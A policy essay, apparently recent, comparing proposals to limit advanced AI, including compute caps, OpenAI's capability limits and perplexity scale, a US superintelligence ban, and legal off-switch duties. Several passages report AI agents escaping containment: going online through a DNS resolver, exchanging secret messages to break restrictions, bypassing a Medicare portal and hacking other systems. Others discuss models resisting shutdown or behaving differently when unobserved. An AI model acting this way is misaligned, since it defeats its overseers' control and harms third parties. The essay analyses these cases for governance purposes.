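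The institute lists eight demands of its own. It wants federal, state and local leaders to strengthen collective bargaining, limit harmful uses of AI at work, protect copyright, and build training around workers' needs. It also wants workers to have a voice in AI research and development, and governments to require transparency, follow good practice when they buy AI, and protect workers' civil rights.

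Most of these requests are as general as FLI's principles, but collective bargaining can produce enforceable rules without an AI statute. If the hospital's radiologists negotiated a contract clause that let them override the scan reader, their union could enforce it through arbitration or the courts. The clause would protect the radiologists first, and patients would have no part in negotiating it.

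### Dignity and power in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic Church's modern teaching on society also began with work. In 1891 Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, about the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIV (2026) timed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for its 135th anniversary, and treats AI as the equivalent upheaval of the present. He credits technology with greatly improving people's lives over the centuries and does not consider it hostile to humanity in itself, but he is concerned about who controls it. He writes that states used to guide innovation, but its main drivers are now private companies, which often work across borders and have more resources than many governments. This makes their power harder to see and to direct towards the common good.

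The encyclical bases its argument on the equal dignity of all human beings, which in Catholic teaching comes from their creation in the image of God. On this view, a person loses no dignity when a machine does their job better. Human rights follow from dignity, and Leo gives them "supreme value". This is a firmer position than that of policy papers that treat rights as one item in a list, although readers who do not share the theology would need another reason to accept it.

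Leo sets out five principles of the Church's social teaching: the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity, solidarity and social justice. The common good means the conditions that allow everyone to flourish, so a higher average income would not be enough. The universal destination of goods is the doctrine that the world's resources are meant for everybody. Subsidiarity requires larger authorities to leave families, associations and local bodies the decisions they can make well, and to help them with the rest.

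Leo explains his view through two biblical stories. The builders of Babel had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and in his reading they sacrificed human dignity to efficiency. When Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, he gave each family a section and listened to their concerns. The second story comes close to illustrating subsidiarity. In the hospital example, subsidiarity would give doctors, nurses and patients a part in deciding how to use the scan reader. But a single hospital cannot inspect how a company trained its model, so subsidiarity also supports national regulation of developers.

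Leo calls for "adequate regulatory tools" to uphold justice and curb the distorting effects of technological power, but adds that "the issue is not limited to regulation" and that people must also ask who holds this power and what they want it for. His chapter on technology and dominance describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and discusses responsibility and transparency as parts of governing it. Transparency matters to his argument because people cannot direct a power they cannot see. In the Nehemiah story, responsibility belongs to everyone from priests to artisans. This is an attractive picture of a community, but like the OECD's clause on overriding AI, it is weak because it names nobody in particular.

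An encyclical has no force in civil law, so its effect depends on the people it persuades. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which the organisers presented as an outgrowth of the encyclical, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). Leaders of the Future of Life Institute have also visited the pope, according to its newsletter of 5 November.

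### Aguirre's case against building AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) goes further than either the declaration or the pope because he wants governments to prevent AGI as well as superintelligence, at least until people can control it. The essay is his own opinion, not FLI's official position.

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (performing them as well as human experts). A self-driving car has autonomy but not generality. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining all three, because that would let a machine replace a person completely. When he wrote in March 2025, he thought autonomy lagged behind the other two.

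He argues that because a model learns in training to achieve goals without anyone specifying how, developers can't reliably predict or explain what it will do. More capable systems, he says, would also act much faster than people. "How can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" he asks. He concludes that AGI would absorb power from its owners instead of giving them power.

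The weakest step in Aguirre's argument is the claim that people can't control what they don't fully understand. People control some things they don't fully understand, such as the companies they regulate, by limiting what those things can do and punishing bad results. Aguirre would reply that this stops working when the system being controlled thinks hundreds of times faster than people and can improve itself. He may be right about superintelligence, but this is less obvious for a system that only matches human experts.

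However, much of his case holds even if AGI always obeys instructions. A few companies could use it to take over most of the economy. AGI could also put most office workers out of work within a few years and help more people build weapons of mass destruction. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AGI might start a war to prevent it.

### Caps, liability and licences

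In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre sets out a four-part plan. The first part is accounting, which would require developers to report the compute used for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the speed of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Developers would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates, and eventually each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the compute used to produce it.

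Under the counting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total compute includes fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any other model whose outputs it learned from. This would prevent developers from getting under a threshold by using a little compute to copy a larger model. If a developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model would count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

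Aguirre then proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed of a running system. The cap on total compute is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, but it would stop development rather than trigger duties as those thresholds do. In March 2025, no existing model had reached this cap. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, a developer that was at a tenth of the cap in March 2025 would have reached it by November 2026, so the cap might now restrict the largest companies immediately.

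The caps are less restrictive for models that gain ability by reasoning at length. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and runs it for a day at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a tenth of the speed limit. The run adds about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the total is roughly a ninetieth of the cap.

Aguirre intends liability to work sooner than regulation. Under ordinary US rules, a victim usually has to show that a company was at fault. For systems with all three of his properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, under which the company pays for harm even if it was careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim awarded $10 million could collect all of it from either the developer or the deployer, and the two companies would then have to divide the bill. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

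A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that the system used no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. The hospital's scan reader would qualify as narrow and passive, so the patient would gain nothing from this part of the plan, which Aguirre designed for AGI.

The last part is licensing, with stricter rules for systems that have more of the three properties. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

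| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on risk, plus a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
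| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The tiers partly make up for the weakness of the caps, because a model that reasons its way to expert ability would move up a tier however little compute it used. But the properties are hard to judge. Aguirre puts MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, in RT-2 because he rates it strong in generality and intelligence. He rates GPT-4 strong only in generality, so it falls in RT-1. A regulator who followed these examples would examine a game-playing program more closely than a chatbot with millions of users.

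### Enforcement, lost benefits and rivals

Aguirre disagrees with critics who doubt that anyone could enforce such limits, because AI depends on hardware that is much harder to copy than software. One firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments could require each chip to stop after a set amount of work unless it receives permission to continue, so withholding permission would switch the model off. They could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back.

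Aguirre concedes that this would get harder. Chips are becoming cheaper, so the rules would have to cover ever smaller clusters, and he expects complaints about surveillance. Better algorithms are a more serious problem. He cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for leading models, a capability that needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 10²⁶ after about two and a half years. He admits that a cap would then not be useful for long. The agency in charge could lower it, but each reduction would affect more companies and more harmless uses, so the caps are best understood as a way to gain a few years.

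Limits on AI could also cost people its benefits. *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the most pro-human societies have been those that adopted new tools, such as the printing press, electricity and antibiotics, and governed them wisely. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre replies that governments should block only uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while developers build many other kinds of AI. He calls these "Tool AI" and expects them to speed up medicine and science.

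The historical examples are weak evidence against his view, because antibiotics and printing presses are tools in his sense and do not pursue goals. But he does not show that tools would produce the same cures as quickly as AGI. If they took five years longer, people would die in the meantime, and a full defence of the plan would have to weigh those deaths against the risks the plan avoids.

Rivals who refuse to comply are the hardest problem. Aguirre accepts that at least the United States and China would each have to choose not to build superintelligence, since others have rarely kept major powers from a technology they badly wanted. He proposes that the US government first ask companies to pause training runs above the cap, while warning other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an inspection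 agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out, a kind of pressure that China's AI initiative opposes.

Verification could reassure governments that want to stop developing AGI, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop. Aguirre's reason is his claim that AGI would take power away from whoever built it. But he also warns that AGI could let a handful of companies dominate everyone else, and a government that believed it could keep control of AGI would see that as a reason to cheat.

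## What limits on superintelligence do governments, legislators and companies propose?

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control and proposed naming it the Manchester Compact. The same day, OpenAI's leaders asked rival companies to accept limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced a much harsher proposal, a US law called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None of these proposals is in force, and they differ most in who would have to obey them.

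| Proposal | Who would be bound | What would trigger the limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments that agree to it; developers only if those governments pass laws | Nothing specified | Independent experts, not yet named |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers of frontier models that choose to join | Reaching a capability threshold; OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first one | Nobody named |
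| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or organisation under US law | Building superintelligence, or a system with certain dangerous abilities | A new federal department |

### The Manchester Compact and the letter behind it

Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Finally, the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

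Incident reporting and outside checks would be the easiest of these to write into law, because they require specific acts from developers. Burnham's government already has a model for the reporting rule in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require reports of serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours and bring tougher fines for companies that skimp on security. A similar rule for AI would need a deadline and a definition of "incident", and the compact has neither so far.

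The guardrail on control is much harder to enforce, as Burnham's advisers had just told him. The AI Security Institute is a research body inside Britain's science department that tests advanced models. Its directors set out the risks in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, which Burnham had them publish the next day. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developers want, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The institute said existing methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

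The directors were particularly worried about the automation of AI research. They cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) add in *How to govern self-improving AI* that Anthropic's models now write more than 80 percent of the code the company merges, up from low single figures in early 2025, and that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development work.

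These figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up progress. A company could merge twice as much code and gain little from it. Ginns and colleagues report better evidence from METR, an independent evaluation group. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and that AI's help with research explains most of the acceleration.

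If the institute is right, no developer can fully meet the guardrail on control today. Burnham has not proposed a consequence for failing to meet it. None of the four guardrails sets a level of capability at which development must stop, although he speaks of drawing "a line in the sand". Governments could therefore agree to the whole compact while their companies continue to train more capable models, provided that the companies disclose the risks and give experts access.

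### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham announced in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal, presenting the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain then takes over the presidency for 2027, with that year's summit in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

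The British government wants international agreement before it introduces an AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. In the meantime, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they can decline.

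There is a reasonable case for seeking a G20 agreement before passing a British law, because Britain hosts few of the leading developers and its law would not reach most of them. But the G20 cannot legislate, so any agreement will need national laws before it can bind a company. Under the present plan, Britain might start writing its bill only after the summit, whereas a government with a bill ready could act as soon as the summit ended.

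### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had made a more modest proposal in September. It called for a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier models, together with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents, and argued that the United States should lead. The proposal has much in common with Burnham's guardrails on disclosure and checking.

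In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman added a proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that their aim of human empowerment is a reason both to set this limit and to keep building AI. They don't think alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, would be enough. They write that even a perfectly aligned system that was "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

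The hospital's doctors could face a small version of this problem if they can override a system that plans treatment but cannot follow its complicated reasoning. Even if the system always tries to help the patient, they would have no basis for deciding when to override it.

Altman and Brockman propose as a principle that AI's capability relative to people should be limited, though the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their second principle is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

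The clause about human abilities could weaken the limit considerably. A doctor with an AI assistant can do more than one without, so if "people" includes people using AI, every improvement in AI would raise both the human baseline and the level of AI permitted. A fixed baseline, such as experts working without AI, would avoid this, but OpenAI has not proposed one.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to test whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards depend on monitoring, since people cannot correct behaviour they do not notice. But an OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are becoming so aware of their situation that tests no longer show how they would act if they believed nobody was watching. On this view, models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and going more slowly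 will not solve the problem.

Testers can partly check whether monitors work by planting misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors catch it. Catching 95 of 100 planted attempts is real evidence that the monitors work, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, and a more capable model may find others. Passing the monitorability test should therefore count for less as models improve, which is the opposite of a limit that loosens over time.

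### What perplexity measures

A threshold also needs a scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives a formula equivalent to:

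perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a phrase has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

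OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its score corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness the result. Perplexity measures that process directly and, unlike training compute, also captures gains from better algorithms. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

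### Why perplexity may track capability poorly

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so developers can't compare scores across models with different vocabularies, according to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. Suppose one model splits a phrase into three tokens and another into six, and each gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Regulators could remove this effect by measuring perplexity per character.

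Choosing the text is harder. Rivals cannot test their models on OpenAI's internal source code unless OpenAI shares it. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it, which would inflate their scores. A fair test would need text that an outside body kept secret from every developer and replaced regularly.

Models also improve after the stage that perplexity measures, through further training and longer reasoning on each answer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much this matters for models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent.

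Ivanov concludes that a cap that froze perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. If frontier models gained 10 points a year without a cap, they might still gain about 5 with one. He is not sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. They might improve faster than it suggests under a cap, because companies that could no longer improve their predictors would put more money into everything else.

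Perplexity has a further drawback as the scale for a limit "relative to people". People are bad at guessing the exact next word, and language models probably overtook them at it years ago, long before they could do most human work. A perplexity score can show that one model predicts better than another, but not how close either is to a human expert. OpenAI would have to measure that with other tests and then match the results to a perplexity score. Perplexity therefore can't define the limit, though it would be useful as an early warning that a new model needs those tests, much as training compute is now.

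### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft focuses on what superintelligence is for rather than how capable it is. In 2025 it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports.

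This is a goal for a product, and it restricts Microsoft less than OpenAI's proposal would restrict OpenAI. It has no thresholds, and Microsoft would judge for itself whether a system served humanity. Suleyman does at least promise to stop work on any system that might "run away". OpenAI's proposal could one day give outsiders a number to check, if companies agreed on one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

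Sanders and Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence by law rather than leave the limit to companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way on to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The sponsors also list earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and complain that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models later in September.

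Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. The ban covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026), the bill also lists "precursor" traits that would make a system illegal. The sponsors give subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous abilities.

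Their two public documents differ on these abilities. In the press release, the ban covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands. In the summary, the definition of superintelligence omits such abilities, and the new department would supervise their removal. A company whose model resisted shutdown would be breaking the law under the press release, but under the summary it might only have to fix the model under supervision. This matters because the penalties include prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company.

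The bill would pause "advanced AI development" until the new department was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, from development to use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Neither public document defines "advanced" or sets a date for the pause to end. A president could prolong the pause by delaying the appointment of the department's leaders, or shorten it by quickly approving weak rules. A deadline, with interim rules if the department missed it, would reduce both risks. Sanders had not released the full text when he announced the bill, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

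### Would the bill outlaw AI that people already use?

Reason's headline argues that the ban would make criminals of people who build today's AI. The definition gives this objection some force because it sets no number for "a broad range of domains or tasks" and also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the human level. A prosecutor could also quote Brockman, who welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The dangerous abilities could also bring today's AI under the ban, since the sponsors themselves point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI hacked into other companies' systems.

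Covering some existing models is part of the sponsors' aim. Casar argues that companies already have models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and wants Congress to ban such systems immediately. His position is consistent, but it fits the pause better than the permanent ban. If GPT-6 Astra counted as superintelligence, the department would have to supervise its destruction, even if OpenAI could show that it had fixed the dangerous behaviour. Legislators could avoid this by allowing existing models to stay in use under supervision and requiring destruction only for systems that nobody can make safe.

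### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*. The Future of Life Institute had pressed for something similar two months earlier. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state with a call for immediate limits on AI companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would restrict how companies build AI rather than how capable it is, so courts would not have to decide whether a model is as capable as a well-educated adult.

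Legislators who wanted to ban recursive self-improvement would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to exempt a system. Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a system proposing, carrying out, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor "without human involvement". A company could escape a ban with that wording by having one employee approve each change. The ban might also allow OpenAI's published goal of building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain "part of the self-improvement loop".

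Legislators could instead ban AI from leading research on more capable AI. Such a ban would be harder to evade, but by Anthropic's own figures it would also cover about a quarter of the company's current research and development. Inspectors would need access to internal records, because the work happens inside companies, often on unreleased models. Ginns and colleagues prefer oversight to a ban, but oversight would require the same access.

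### Does OpenAI gain from rules it helps to write?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls OpenAI's proposal a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. He is right about the proposal as it stands, because its limit has no number and so doesn't restrict anyone.

A company could also gain from a real limit that it helped to design. OpenAI knows the perplexity scores of its models, including those still in training, so it could favour a first threshold just beyond its next release. If proof of adequate safeguards cost $50 million per model, OpenAI could afford it more easily than a small competitor could. Rules like these would protect OpenAI's position without making its models much safer.

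OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman (2026) had already written in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be democratic and "not just made by AI labs". Pachocki, also of OpenAI, admits that publishing the company's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, and accepting that disadvantage is some evidence of good faith. A ceiling on capability would also restrict the leading company first and give the others time to catch up.

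That last point makes self-interest a poor explanation for wanting any ceiling, but self-interest is still a good reason not to let OpenAI choose the measure, the first threshold or the standard of proof. A public body such as the AI Security Institute could set all three after consulting every developer, including those too small to have a policy department.

### Would the work move abroad?

A country that limits AI on its own may lose the research to countries that don't. To address this, Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. OpenAI cites the same worry in arguing for shared limits, since a cautious developer would otherwise fall behind. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

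Relocation is probably a smaller problem than competition from developers already working abroad. A company can move its headquarters in months, but it would need years to rebuild its data centres, and the US government could refuse to let it export the chips. Developers already abroad could keep working while American companies paused, and the pause would then affect who built superintelligence first but not whether it was built.

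This is why Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives the Manchester Compact a better starting point than one country's law. But if Congress enforced a ban with export controls, a kind of pressure China's 2023 initiative opposes, China would have more reason to refuse a joint limit. China might be more willing to accept a limit that bound American companies just as strictly and let Chinese inspectors verify compliance.

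## How does a principle become an enforceable duty?

To turn a principle such as "people should be able to switch off powerful AI" into a duty, legislators must specify whom the duty binds, what triggers it, what the party must do, what evidence it must keep, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Most of the proposals on superintelligence leave out some of these details. For example, neither the Manchester Compact nor OpenAI's shared limits includes a penalty.

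The data breach rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out a complete duty. The table compares this duty with the off-switch principle in the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration.

| Part of the duty | GDPR rule on data breaches | Off-switch principle |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | Nobody named |
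| What triggers it | Learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | An AI system being "powerful" |
| What the party must do | Notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible | Have a way for human operators to shut the system down "promptly" |
| What evidence it must keep | A record of every breach, its effects and the response | None |
| Who checks | The national data protection authority | Nobody named |
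| What follows a breach | A fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Nothing |

A fine deters few companies if nobody checks compliance, and an inspector who arrives after an incident can learn little without records. A drafter therefore has to write all six parts together.

### Which systems, and who may stop them?

American legislators have started to propose specific duties for AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new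 bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to grant these powers before its newly elected members take their seats (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Binding only the developer, the obvious party, may not be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A drafter could also bind the companies that own the data centres. This would not help with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Legislators would have to exempt those models or forbid their release, and forbidding release is a much bigger decision than requiring an off switch.

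The drafter then has to say which systems need the switch. A compute threshold is simple, but it misses models that gain ability by reasoning for longer. The drafter could instead use the company's own list of dangerous models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds. The company's voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. But if the law attached duties to the models on the voluntary list, OpenAI would have a reason to list fewer of them.

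A separate trigger determines when somebody must use the switch. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the framework's "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level. EU law requires the largest developers to have such a policy, but a duty to have a policy is weaker than a duty to stop. A better trigger would be an event that outsiders can verify, such as a model accessing the internet without permission.

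Legislators also disagree about who should order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the switch with the companies. A company's engineers know most about a problem and can act fastest, but stopping costs their employer money. An official has no such conflict, but depends on the company for information and might shut down a model for political reasons. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The law could require companies to stop a system after certain events and let an official order it stopped only if they fail to, with a court reviewing the official's order soon afterwards.

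### What 35 seconds covers

"Promptly" needs a specific time limit, and OpenAI has published a figure. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system, also called Control Room, tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the training and testing of agents. It also stops the output if Control Room breaks down. The figure applies to OpenAI's research computers, so a drafter can't assume that the company could stop ChatGPT as quickly.

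The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to intervene. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up website addresses. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, Stan reports, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

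The agent therefore kept its connection for roughly 2 hours and 42 minutes. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately given an order, and a 35-second switch had worked, the agent would have kept it for about 15 and a half minutes. The switch would account for less than 4 percent of that time, so cutting the limit from 35 seconds to 10 would make almost no difference. Nearly all of the delay would still come from noticing the problem and reacting to it.

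A good law would therefore set a second deadline, counted from the alert. For example, if nobody had decided what to do within five minutes, the job would stop by default. This rule would sometimes interrupt harmless work. In research, that wastes computing time, which seems acceptable, but a false stop could hurt patients if a hospital relied on the model. The hospital would need a fallback, such as enough doctors on duty to read the scans themselves.

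### A switch that works only on paper

Suppose a legislature copies OpenAI's number: "The developer of a powerful AI system must maintain a mechanism that can stop it within 35 seconds of an order, and must test the mechanism once a year." A company could obey this rule and still repeat the September failure, because the rule doesn't require anyone to give the order. The company could also run its annual test on a single idle job, with its best engineers watching.

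An annual test would usually miss an occasional fault in an off-switch. A switch that fails one time in 20 has a 95 percent chance of passing a single test. If each test is independent, it has a 54 percent chance of passing twelve monthly tests in a row, but only a 7 percent chance of passing 52 weekly ones, so weekly tests would expose the fault in most years. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order under which, Stan reports, officials should promote an off-switch for frontier models and keep verifying that it works.

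The Pro-Human AI Declaration says that nobody should design AI systems so that they can resist shutdown, but this wording leaves a loophole. A model learns much of its behaviour in training without anyone designing it, so the developer of a model that resisted shutdown could truthfully deny having designed it to. The duty should depend on what the model does in tests, whatever its developer intended.

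Here is how a drafter might repair the clause.

| Part of the duty | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The developer | The developer and any data-centre company that runs the model for it |
| What triggers it | A system being "powerful", then an order | A model above a compute threshold or a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, then an alert about unauthorised activity |
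| What the party must do | Stop the system within 35 seconds of an order | Decide within five minutes of an alert, or the job stops by default; end all output within 60 seconds of the decision; test weekly |
| What evidence it must keep | None | Times of each alert, decision and final output, in a log that neither the model nor the research team can edit |
| Who checks | Nobody | A regulator that can order unannounced tests on live jobs |
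| What follows a breach | Nothing | A fine, and no restart until the switch passes; a smaller fine for failures the company reports within 24 hours |

The stronger clause sets the limit at 60 seconds because OpenAI's system is new and other developers may need some margin. The reporting deadline matters because companies otherwise choose when to tell people. OpenAI published its account of the September failure within five days. But another of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

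The size of the fine matters too. After the September failure, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one involved. OpenAI accepted these setbacks voluntarily, and a less careful company might not. If ignoring an alert saved a company $20 million and regulators discovered one breach in ten, any fine below $200 million would leave the company better off on average.

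### Broad standards or precise rules?

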